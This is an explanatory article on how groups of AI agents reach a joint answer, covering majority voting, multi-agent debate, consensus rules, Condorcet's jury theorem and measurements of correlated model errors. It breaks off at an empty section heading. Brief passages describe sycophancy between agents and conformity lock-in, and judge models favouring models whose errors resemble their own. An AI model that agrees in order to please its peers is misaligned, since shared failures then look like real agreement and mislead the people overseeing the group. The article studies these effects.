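# Independent judgement and consensus in groups of AI agents

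## In what ways can a group of AI agents form a belief?

A group of AI agents is a set of language models, or several copies of one model, that work on the same question and return a single answer. The agents may answer separately and have a program count their votes, read one another's answers before voting, or discuss the question until they agree. The method matters because the same initial answers can lead to different results, and unanimity after a long discussion is a different kind of evidence from unanimity among agents that never saw one another's work.

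Software companies already use such groups. The AI developer Anthropic uses one to review nearly every change to its own code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a team of agents that look for bugs in parallel, check the findings to remove false alarms and rank the rest by severity. A human still decides whether to approve the change. The share of changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before the system was introduced to 54% afterwards. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but this figure doesn't count bugs that all the agents missed.

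Another use is a panel of model judges, in which several models grade the same piece of work and a rule combines the grades. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) summarised a test that Yuxiang Wei and colleagues reported in December 2026, which applied this idea to scientific peer review. Eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences.

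### Why one model gives different answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how the software draws. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution, so less likely tokens come up more often, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains. Because each token depends on the ones before it, an early difference can lead the model to a different line of reasoning and a different answer.

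In much of the research on group answers, an agent is a language model, or one copy of it, that receives a question and produces its own answer, so several copies of one model can form a group. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "agent" for a model that also plans, can use tools and keeps a memory between calls.

Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical runs. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported sending one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. The runs produced 80 different texts, which all matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The runs differed because servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size, which changes with the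 load, affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is sometimes enough to change which token the model picks.

Those texts differed in wording but agreed on the fact, since Queens is in New York City. The answers themselves can also differ. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o each of 198 graduate-level science questions three times in identical, separate calls, and 22.4% of the pairs of answers disagreed.

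Twenty runs of a model are not equivalent to twenty people, though. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compared a model's ratings of sentences with those of human participants. Across 20 samples per item at each temperature setting, the model's ratings barely varied at any temperature from 0 to 2. Temperature can only spread samples over the distribution the model already has, so if nearly all the probability is on one response, the model keeps giving that response. Copies of a model therefore disagree mainly where the model is unsure, and they tend to repeat its confident errors.

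### What it means for a group to believe something

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* sets out several accounts of group belief. On the summative account, a group believes something if all or almost all of its members do. Margaret Gilbert holds instead that the members must jointly commit to believing it as a body. Alexander Bird adds a distributed model, in which the members need not all hold the group's belief. The standard example is the crew of a large ship, where sailors take separate bearings and a plotter combines them into a position. Christian List and Philip Pettit study judgement aggregation, which uses rules to turn the members' judgements into a group judgement.

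Aggregation suits AI agents best, since it requires no view on whether a language model has beliefs in the human sense. The group's belief is the answer that its procedure returns. Some members may reject that answer, and majority voting can even produce a set of answers that no consistent member would give. For example, three judges might have to decide whether a defendant had a duty not to do something, whether the defendant did it, and whether the defendant is therefore liable. The first judge says yes to all three. The second accepts only the duty and the third accepts only the act, so both reject liability. Majorities therefore accept the duty and the act but reject liability, even though the first two together entail it under the law. Agents that vote on the steps of an argument can reach the same kind of contradiction, so a designer has to decide whether they vote on the steps or only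 on the conclusion.

### One question, three procedures

Suppose that three agents, A, B and C, receive the question "Which country has the most time zones?" Russia, with eleven, is the tempting answer. The correct one is France, which has twelve because of its overseas territories. An invented run might go like this:

| Step | What each agent sees | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening answer | The question alone | Russia | France | Russia |
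| First revision | All three opening answers, with reasons | France | France | Russia |
| Second revision | All three revised answers, with reasons | France | France | France |

*Independent belief formation* stops after the opening answers. No agent sees another's work, and a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, combines the answers. In this example the group reports Russia by two votes to one, which is wrong, though voting of this kind can improve on a single answer. "Independent" means only that the agents do not communicate. Their errors may still be statistically dependent, as Hao and colleagues point out about their own experiment.

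In *negotiated belief formation*, the agents read one another's answers and reasons, may revise their own, and then vote or submit their answers to a judge. Here A finds B's list of French territories convincing and switches to France, while C does not. If they vote after one revision, the group reports France by two to one, and C's dissent is recorded.

*Consensus-based belief formation* continues the exchange until all the agents, or enough of them, agree, and takes the answer they agree on as the group's. C gives in during the second revision, and the group unanimously reports France. If B had instead given in to the two agents that said Russia at the start, the group would have agreed one round sooner, but on the wrong country. The final report would show three matching answers in either case.

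Designers must also decide how much agreement is enough. Kaesberg and colleagues compared thresholds of more than 50%, more than 66% and all of the agents. In the framework that *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) uses, the agents speak in turn and each says whether it agrees with the previous statement. An agent can therefore join a consensus without working out its own answer, unless the protocol makes every agent write a draft first. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a separate prompt, a "strict consensus judge", to decide whether the agents agree. The judge treats spelling variants as the same answer and rejects answers that only partly overlap. If the agents do not converge, a moderator prompt picks the most likely answer from all the rounds, so the group's reported belief is one model's choice among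 the members' views.

Research papers use the word "voting" to mean different things. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, uses it for reasoning that runs in parallel until the final step. In Kaesberg and colleagues' experiments, the agents discuss for three turns before they vote, so the procedure is negotiated. Their groups, built on the small model Llama 3 8B, needed an average of 1.42 rounds to reach a consensus and 3.38 to reach a decision by vote. The difference is weak evidence of how readily agents settle a question, because they could not vote before the third turn.

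### The common debate protocol

Most experiments on discussion among agents build on *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Its experiments usually had three copies of the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo debate for two rounds.

In *multi-agent debate*, each copy first answers the question alone and explains its reasoning. A program then shows every agent the others' full responses and asks it to update its answer, using them as additional information. All the agents revise at the same time, so each one reads what the others wrote in the previous round. The program can repeat this step any number of times. Despite the method's name, the agents are not assigned opposing sides. Du and colleagues found their agents "agreeable", and some of the groups converged on wrong answers.

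Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give the protocol a compact mathematical form. Let $x$ be the question and $y_{i,t}$ the answer of agent $i$ after $t$ rounds of debate. The opening answer $y_{i,0}$ is a random draw from the answers that the agent might give to $x$. In every later round

$$y_{i,t} = D(x; R_{i,t}),$$

where $R_{i,t}$ is the set of previous answers that agent $i$ can see, its own included, and $D$ stands for one round of reading and revising. After $T$ rounds the group reports $V(y_{1,T}, \ldots, y_{N,T})$, where $V$ picks the most frequent answer among the $N$ agents. If $T$ is 0, this is an ordinary majority vote. An experimenter can therefore compare the vote before the debate with the vote after it and read off what the discussion added. (Whether it adds accuracy is in dispute.) The set $R_{i,t}$ is also open to design: every agent may see every other, or only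 a few neighbours, or a central agent may collect the responses and write the update.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) numbers the opening answers as round 1, while Choi and colleagues number them as round 0, so "two rounds" may mean one revision or two. Both papers start with groups of identical copies of one model, whose opening answers differ only through sampling.

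### What agreement can mean

If three agents are asked which country has the most time zones and all answer "France", each may have counted the overseas territories. If all three answer "Russia", they may have learned the same association between Russia's size and its time zones from similar training text, or one may have answered first and the other two copied it. Three answers give much more support than one only in the first case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem among humans, in which a layperson finds that many experts agree but doesn't know that a single persuasive teacher trained them all. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that when AI agents' failures have a common cause, they can look exactly like genuine agreement to the person overseeing the agents.

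Keeping the agents apart prevents them from copying each other, but it doesn't remove any bias they already have. Discussion can expose a bias if one agent has the missing fact, as B did, but it also lets agents copy each other. Copying is also hard to identify afterwards. Hao and colleagues recorded 2,436 cases in which a GPT-4o agent changed its answer after seeing its peers' choices. In 1,342 of these cases, the agent also changed its answer in a *reflection control*, a parallel run that asked it to reconsider without showing it any peer's answer. More than half of the apparent influence may therefore have been the model's own instability.

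A group can also reach an accurate decision without agreeing, or agree on a wrong one. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) gave six agents separate facts about a company's staffing needs, including one contract that appeared twice and another that the client had cancelled. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models, and the group's decision was the median of their estimates. When the agents could share explanations, the decision was accurate in 164 of 240 runs, but in 72 of those the members still disagreed. When they could share only numbers, they agreed in 38 of 240 runs and were wrong in 37 of those.

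Independent, imperfect agents should be expected to disagree. If nine such agents each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 90% of the time, but all nine agree only about 4% of the time. Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, finds a turning point at an individual accuracy of 80%. If each of $n$ agents is right with probability $p$ above one half, the chance of unanimity shrinks roughly as $p^n$, and the chance of a wrong majority roughly as $(2\sqrt{p(1-p)})^n$. The two rates are equal when $p = 0.8$. Below that, as the group grows, the probability of some dissent approaches 1 faster than the probability of a correct majority does. Frequent unanimity on hard questions is therefore a reason to suspect a common bias or copying.

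A *shared blind spot* is a kind of question that many models get wrong, often with the same wrong answer. A likely example comes from the peer-review experiment, where, according to Newsroom America, the eight models' combined reviews missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found. Human reviewers also overlook flaws, so their reviews are an imperfect standard. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

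That movement is *conformity*, which means moving towards the answer that others give, for whatever reason. The reason may be a good one, as it was when A switched to France. *Sycophancy between agents* is narrower and means agreeing for the sake of agreement. B would be sycophantic if it dropped France merely because A and C kept repeating "Russia" without addressing the overseas territories.

*Lock-in* takes more time. For example, the agents might enter "Russia" in a shared file, and every agent that joins later might read the file, repeat the answer and add its own confirmation. Eventually, most of them might answer "France" if asked alone, but each sees the long list of confirmations and adds another.

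## When do many independent answers beat one?

Under the right conditions, a vote among agents that answer independently is more accurate than any one of them. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out one set of conditions in 1785. Researchers now use his result, Condorcet's jury theorem, to argue for polling several AI models, or one model several times.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

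The theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Every voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, called the voter's competence, and $p$ is above one half. The voters are independent, meaning that whether one is right doesn't change the probability that another is. The group adopts the majority answer and has an odd number of members, so it cannot tie. Under these assumptions, the group is more likely to be right the larger it is, and the probability approaches 1.

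For $n$ voters, let $m = (n+1)/2$ be the smallest majority. The probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{h=m}^{n} \binom{n}{h} p^h (1-p)^{n-h}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $h$ voters are right, and $\binom{n}{h}$ counts the ways of choosing which ones. If three voters are each right 70% of the time, exactly two can be right in three ways, with a total probability of $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$. All three are right with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. This rises to 83.7% with five voters and about 90% with nine.

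When each voter is barely better than chance, a majority vote needs far more voters to be reliable. *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Estlund, 1994) gives the example of voters who are each right 51% of the time. The majority is right 62% of the time with 250 voters and 98% of the time with 10,000.

The effect reverses if competence is below one half. Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, show why by adding two voters to a group. The newcomers can change the outcome only if the group was one vote away from the other answer. They rescue it if the wrong side led by one and both newcomers are right, and they spoil it if the right side led by one and both are wrong. The difference between the two probabilities is

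$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{n}{m} \left[p(1-p)\right]^m (2p-1).$$

The last factor in this expression is negative when $p$ is below one half, and everything else is positive. Nine voters who are each right 30% of the time reach a correct majority only about 10% of the time. On a question that misleads most of the agents, adding agents makes the majority less likely to be right.

Real groups mix strong and weak voters. In 1989 Owen, Grofman and Feld proved that majority accuracy still approaches 1 as a group grows if average competence is above one half, and approaches 0 if it is below. That result concerns large groups, and in a small group, adding weaker agents can reduce accuracy. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and two weaker agents join it, all of them independent. If the newcomers are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time, less often than the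 strong agent alone. The newcomers must each be right more than 75% of the time for the majority to be more accurate than the strong agent. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats such differences in competence as the main threat to the idea that larger groups are more reliable.

Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the theorem in 2001 to questions with more than two possible answers, as Karge (2026) notes in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*. The group uses plurality voting, in which the answer with the most votes wins. Voters can be right less than half the time, as long as each is more likely to pick the correct answer than any given wrong one. For example, if each agent picks the right answer out of four 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time, three agents that break ties at random are right 44.8% of the time,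 and a very large group is almost always right.

If most of the errors fall on the same wrong option, agents that are right 40% of the time no longer gain from voting. Suppose each agent picks that option 50% of the time and the other two wrong options 5% each. A vote of three agents is then right 39.4% of the time, slightly less often than one agent, and a vote of a very large group is almost always wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and that a vote of 15 models scored below the best of them.

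### What a correlated vote is worth

If two agents tend to be wrong on the same questions, the second agent's vote adds less information than an independent vote would. The usual measure of this overlap is the *error correlation*, $r$. It is 0 if one agent's being wrong doesn't change the other's chance of being wrong, and 1 if they are always wrong on the same questions. The *effective number of votes*, calculated from $r$, is the number of independent voters that would provide as much information as the actual group.

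To derive it, let $E_i$ equal 1 if voter $i$ is wrong and 0 if voter $i$ is right. If every voter has competence $p$, each $E_i$ has the variance $v = p(1-p)$. Any two voters have a covariance of $rv$ on average. The share of the $k$ voters who are wrong is the mean of the $E_i$, and its variance adds up $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{E}) = \frac{1}{k^2}\left[kv + k(k-1)rv\right] = \frac{v}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)r\right].$$

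For $k_{\text{eff}}$ independent voters the variance would be $v/k_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

With nine voters and an error correlation of 0.4, the effective number of independent voters is $9/4.2$, or about 2.1. As the number of voters $k$ grows, the effective number rises towards a limit of $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation. Here the limit is 2.5, and it is low even when the correlation is weak. In an example from *Odds Law* (2026), the vote share of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 is about as steady as that of ten independent voters.

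The formula comes from survey sampling, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it to discount interviews with people who resemble one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and obtained 2.18 effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to 21 configurations of model judges and obtained about 2.6.

An effective number of 2.1 means that the group's vote share has the same variance as it would with 2.1 independent voters. The group isn't necessarily as accurate as two voters, because how often the majority is right and how far to trust a unanimous answer also depend on the pattern of shared errors.

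### Why more agreement can be worse evidence

Consider three agents that are each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions. Before the vote, yes and no are equally likely, and the agents are equally reliable in both cases. The probability that a unanimous answer is right is then

$$\frac{P(\text{all right})}{P(\text{all right}) + P(\text{all wrong})}.$$

If the agents are independent, all three are right with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$ and all three are wrong with probability $0.2^3 = 0.008$. When they all agree, they are right 98.5% of the time.

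Now suppose that one question in ten contains a trap that makes every agent wrong. To keep an overall accuracy of 80%, each agent must be right on $0.8/0.9 = 8/9$ of the other questions, and there the agents err independently. The calculation becomes:

- All three right: $0.9 \times (8/9)^3 \approx 0.632$.
- All three wrong: $0.1 + 0.9 \times (1/9)^3 \approx 0.101$.
- Unanimous answer right: $0.632/(0.632 + 0.101) \approx 86\%$.

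With nine agents, the probability that all are right drops to $0.9 \times (8/9)^9 \approx 0.312$. The probability that all are wrong is still 0.1, because the trap catches every agent, however many there are. A unanimous answer is now right only $0.312/0.412 \approx 76\%$ of the time, compared with more than 99.999% if the agents were independent.

On an ordinary question, each agent has an 8/9 chance of being right, so each additional agent multiplies the chance that the whole group is right by 8/9. On a trap question, every agent gives the same wrong answer, however large the group is. As the group grows, a larger share of its unanimous answers therefore comes from traps. With 19 agents, a unanimous answer is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

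A vote with one dissenter can be more reliable than a unanimous one. In this example a trap question fools every agent, so an eight-to-one vote cannot come from a trap, and the eight are almost certainly right. A real trap would probably miss an agent now and then, which makes the eight less certain. Suppose that each agent has a 5% chance of getting a trap question right, and adjust the ordinary questions so that overall accuracy stays at 80%. A nine-to-nothing vote is then right about 82% of the time and an eight-to-one vote about 92% of the time.

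In the original example, the larger group is still more accurate overall, even though its unanimous answers are less trustworthy. The majority is right 86.9% of the time with three agents and 89.9% with nine. Adding more agents can bring this closer to 90% but never above it.

The average correlation cannot show this. Two agents in the trap example are both wrong with probability $0.1 + 0.9 \times (1/9)^2 = 0.111$. If their errors were independent, the probability would be 0.04. Dividing the excess by the variance, 0.16, gives an error correlation of 0.44. A very different group has the same accuracy and the same correlation if 64% of the questions are so easy that every agent is right, and each agent has an independent 4/9 chance of being right on the rest.

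| | One question in ten is a trap | Very easy and hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one agent | 80% | 80% |
| Error correlation | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Effective votes of nine agents | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Majority of nine is right | 89.9% | 77.2% |
| Unanimous answer of nine is right | 76% | 99.7% |

When the agents in the second group all agree, the question was nearly always easy. But the group's majority does worse than a single agent, because voting makes errors more likely on the hard questions, where each agent is right less than half the time. A designer who knew only the first three rows could not tell whether to take a vote, or whether to trust a unanimous one.

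*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analysed the same general effect outside AI, in archaeological evidence, legal evidence and tests of whether a number is prime. It found that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very difficult to reach, and that certain analyses of the prime-number tests understated the false-negative rate by a factor of up to $2^{80}$. Language models show a milder version of the effect than the trap example. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, while 99.99% would be expected if their errors were independent.

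Real shared errors are rarely all-or-nothing. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a smoother model, in which every agent's judgement is a weighted sum of a common factor and a private one, both normally distributed. If the scores behind the votes have a correlation $\rho$ above zero, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

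$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Voting averages out the private factors and leaves the common one. For agents that are right 80% of the time and $\rho = 0.5$, about 12% of the answers remain wrong however many agents vote. ($\rho$ is a correlation between hidden scores, so one cannot put it into the effective-votes formula in place of $r$.) *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a floor of the same kind for ensembles of language models.

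Li and Hai also let the correlation differ between good and bad proposals. If agents share their errors more on bad proposals, near-total approval can be a sign that the proposal is bad. The best rule may accept a proposal that a solid majority of agents approve and reject one that almost all of them approve. An ordinary threshold, such as "at least seven of nine", cannot do this.

The smooth model is only one of many possible patterns. Kaniovski (2008) proved that positive correlation lowers a jury's accuracy in one class of voting models, and also found a family of distributions in which correlation doesn't affect accuracy.

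### What has to be independent?

Philosophers have argued for decades over what counts as an independent vote in Condorcet's jury theorem. John Rawls wrote in 1971 that votes are clearly not independent, because discussion influences them. Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld held that each voter must reach a choice without group deliberation. Jeremy Waldron thought this too strict and held that votes lose their independence only when one voter chooses an option because another did. If Rawls, Grofman and Feld are right, the theorem cannot apply to agents that have read each other's answers, though it still might on Waldron's view.

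Estlund, who recounts these positions, replies that they are about the wrong thing. The theorem needs one voter's *being correct* to be independent of another's, and two voters can satisfy this even if the same opinion leader influences both. In Estlund's example, the leader is right 80% of the time, and voters A and B are each right 60% of the time and agree with the leader 60% of the time. A, B and the leader are all right in 26% of all cases, and A and B are right while the leader is wrong in another 10%. A and B are therefore both right in 36% of cases, which is exactly $0.6 \times 0.6$, so they are independent as the theorem requires.

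The example proves that influence and independence are compatible, but only because two correlations happen to cancel exactly. When the leader is wrong, A and B are perfectly correlated, either both right or both wrong. When the leader is right, they are negatively correlated. Estlund also shows that blind copying does not preserve independence. Voters who follow a 70% accurate leader on a random 70% of questions are right only 58% of the time. To agree with the leader that often and remain independent, they would have to be right at least 70% of the time, which requires knowing better than chance when to disagree.

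In 1992, Krishna Ladha replaced the assumption of independence with a limit on the average correlation between voters. Similarly, Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proved that a suitable voting rule still converges on the right answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. This condition can hold in a large society where each person shares influences with only a few others. It is less plausible for a hundred copies of one model, because they all share the same training.

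Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, approach the question through the causes that voters share, such as sunny weather that makes every juror in a trial more lenient. Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish four kinds of independence, according to what one holds fixed:

| What one holds fixed | When voters who do not influence each other are independent |
|---|---|
| Nothing | If they have no common causes at all |
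| The truth | If the truth is their only common cause |
| All common causes | Always |
| All common causes and the truth | Almost always; exceptions arise if the voters' separate causes, or their votes, help to determine the truth |

Competent voters' votes are usually not independent outright, because they all respond to the truth. Condorcet's theorem normally assumes that votes are independent once the truth is held fixed, which ignores other common influences such as the weather and shared evidence. Independence is far easier to defend if those influences are held fixed too, but the theorem's other assumption, competence, then becomes harder to defend, because the evidence in some cases is misleading. If a pregnancy test gives a false negative, every doctor who relies on it is likely to be wrong, and consulting more doctors makes a wrong majority more likely. Franz Dietrich argued in 2008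 that independence and competence are therefore almost never justified together.

Dietrich and Spiekermann respond with a more modest theorem. They call a problem easy if each voter is right with probability $p$ above one half, and hard if each is right with probability $1-p$. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the share of easy problems. It rises towards that limit if easy problems outnumber hard ones. They defend this condition by pointing out that a voter who noticed being wrong more than half the time could reverse every answer. The defence works only if there are two options and the voter finds out the results. The rise also depends on the two probabilities summing to 1. If they don't, a larger group can do worse even when most problems are easy, as in the second column of the table above.

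This account fits repeated sampling from a language model well. The question and the trained model are common causes of every sample. With both held fixed, separate calls are close to independent draws, so the effect of voting depends on the model's accuracy on *that* question. If it answers a yes/no question correctly 40% of the time, a majority vote of a thousand samples will almost certainly be wrong. A model could score 70% on a benchmark by having a 70% chance of being right on every question, in which case voting removes nearly all its errors, or by always being right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, in which case voting changes nothing.

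Cato and Inoue (2022) brought opinion leaders back into the debate with *Are good leaders truly good?*. If voters know that the leader is more reliable than they are, each rationally follows the leader, and the group is exactly as accurate as the leader, whatever its size. If the leader is less reliable, the voters ignore the advice and Condorcet's theorem applies. Cato and Inoue conclude that a good leader can harm a democracy and a bad leader can help it.

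The same pattern appears when voters copy a leader only some of the time. Consider voters who are each right 55% of the time without help. If the leader is right 80% of the time and each voter copies the leader with probability 0.2, the voters are only $0.8 \times 0.55 = 44\%$ accurate when the leader is wrong. A large group's majority vote then fails along with the leader and is right 80% of the time overall. If the leader is right 60% of the time and each voter copies with probability 0.05, the voters are 52% accurate when the leader is wrong, which is just enough for a very large group to outvote the error.

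*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) relates this kind of copying to the error correlation. If the leader is as accurate as the voters and each voter copies with probability $\pi$, the correlation between two votes is $\pi^2$. Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time. At a copying rate of 20%, the correlation is 0.04, and the majority in a very large group can still correct the leader's mistakes, so its accuracy approaches 100%. At 30%, the correlation is only 0.09, but the majority now repeats all the leader's mistakes and its accuracy approaches 70%, the same as one voter's. The effective-votes formula would give ceilings of 25 and 11 votes, but would not show that the large-group accuracy drops abruptly at a copying rate of about 29%.

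The paradox of the good leader arises only in large electorates, though, and groups of AI agents are usually small. In Cato and Inoue's example with nine voters, the majority is right about 72% of the time under the reliable leader and about 63% under the poor one. A reliable shared source, such as a reference document that every agent reads, can therefore make a small group more accurate even though it makes the agents' errors more alike.

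## How often do different AI models make the same mistake?

Language models from different companies give the same wrong answer far more often than they would if they erred independently. The largest set of measurements comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used recorded answers from two leaderboards. One, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The other, Stanford's HELM, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two wrong answers matched on questions that both got wrong.

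When two models both got a Hugging Face question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average. Most of these questions have ten options, and picking wrong options at random would give 13%. On HELM, where each question has four options, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM chose the same wrong answer more often than chance.

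### Why count only the wrong answers?

How often two models agree, in the sense of both being right or both being wrong, depends mostly on their accuracy. Two models that err independently will agree on 82% of questions if each is right 90% of the time, but on only 50% if each is right half the time. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by using only questions that both models got wrong.

Their measure covers only the cases in which both models fail, so it doesn't show how often that happens. The error correlation $r$ reflects how often models fail together, but not whether their wrong answers match. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, account for both by measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one is wrong. This share is $J \times E$, where $J$ is the probability that both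 are wrong given that at least one is, and $E$ is the probability that their answers match given that both are wrong. If $J$ is 0.5 and $E$ is 0.6, comparing the two models' answers misses 30% of the errors. A plurality vote can still pick the right answer when $J$ is high if $E$ is low, because the wrong votes are then spread over several options.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It takes account of the probabilities that a model gives to all the options, and not just its top choice. Let $p_i(o \mid x)$ be the probability that model $i$ gives to option $o$ on question $x$. Over a set $D$ of questions, the observed agreement is

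$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o \mid x)\,p_2(o \mid x).$$

This is the probability of a match if each model's answer is a random draw from its own distribution. Let $\bar{p}_i$ be the average probability that model $i$ gives to the correct option, and $|O(x)|$ the number of options. Two independent models that spread their errors evenly would agree at the rate

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + (1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}.$$

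CAPA is the excess agreement as a share of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

For example, suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and always put all their probability on one option. Independent models would agree on $0.64 + 0.04/3 \approx 65.3\%$ of the questions. If these two agree on 75%, CAPA is about 0.28. A value of 0 would mean they agree as often as independent models would, and a negative value would mean they agree less often.

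Both teams found that the mistakes of more capable models are more alike. Kim and colleagues still found this after accounting for whether two models came from the same company.

Shared mistakes also distort grading. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key, and the judges favoured models whose errors resembled their own. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

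### Nine judges from seven model families

Kohli measured how much such overlap weakens a vote, using a panel of nine judges from seven model families. The panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main task, MNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their most common label counted as the correct answer. Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets, SNLI and AlphaNLI, and on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses.

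To estimate how well independent judges would perform, Kohli measured how often each judge confused one label with another, separately for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. Kohli then simulated the nine votes 10,000 times per item, drawing each vote independently.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes of nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
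| Majority vote is right | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge is right | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The best judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset. But the best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, and identifying it requires knowing the correct answers. The average judge on MNLI was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel's vote was still about 4.5 percentage points more accurate, on average, than a judge picked at random.

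All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, an *all-wrong rate* of 5.1%. Independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. (*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, also finds far more all-wrong questions than the average correlation between pairs of models predicts.) The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of those, which gives the 90.9% accuracy mentioned earlier. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one judge dissented.

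Weighting the votes unequally made little difference. Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate judges and tried Dawid–Skene, a standard method that infers each judge's tendency to make particular errors from the votes. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the prediction for independent judges on any dataset. A method that uses the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

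### Are the items just ambiguous?

Many of these items arguably have no clear answer. If 55 out of 100 people choose one label and 45 choose another, nine models that all choose the second label may not be wrong, yet the study counts nine correlated errors.

Kohli compared the models with people by drawing ten human labels per item. These were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice the nine models' 2.2 to 2.5. Ambiguous items affect people too, so ambiguity alone can't explain why the models' errors overlap so much more. But the comparison favours people, because the majority human label is treated as the correct answer.

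A better test uses the 179 MNLI items on which at least 80% of the annotators agreed. The panel of nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes on these items. It had 1.99 on RewardBench, where the correct answers don't depend on a vote among annotators. The RewardBench figure is flawed because all nine judges leaned towards whichever response was labelled A, but this bias doesn't affect the MNLI items.

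The correlation therefore holds despite the objection, but the 22-point shortfall on MNLI is less certain. The shortfall was only 6.8 points on RewardBench, where the judges were more accurate.

### Law, estimation and forecasting

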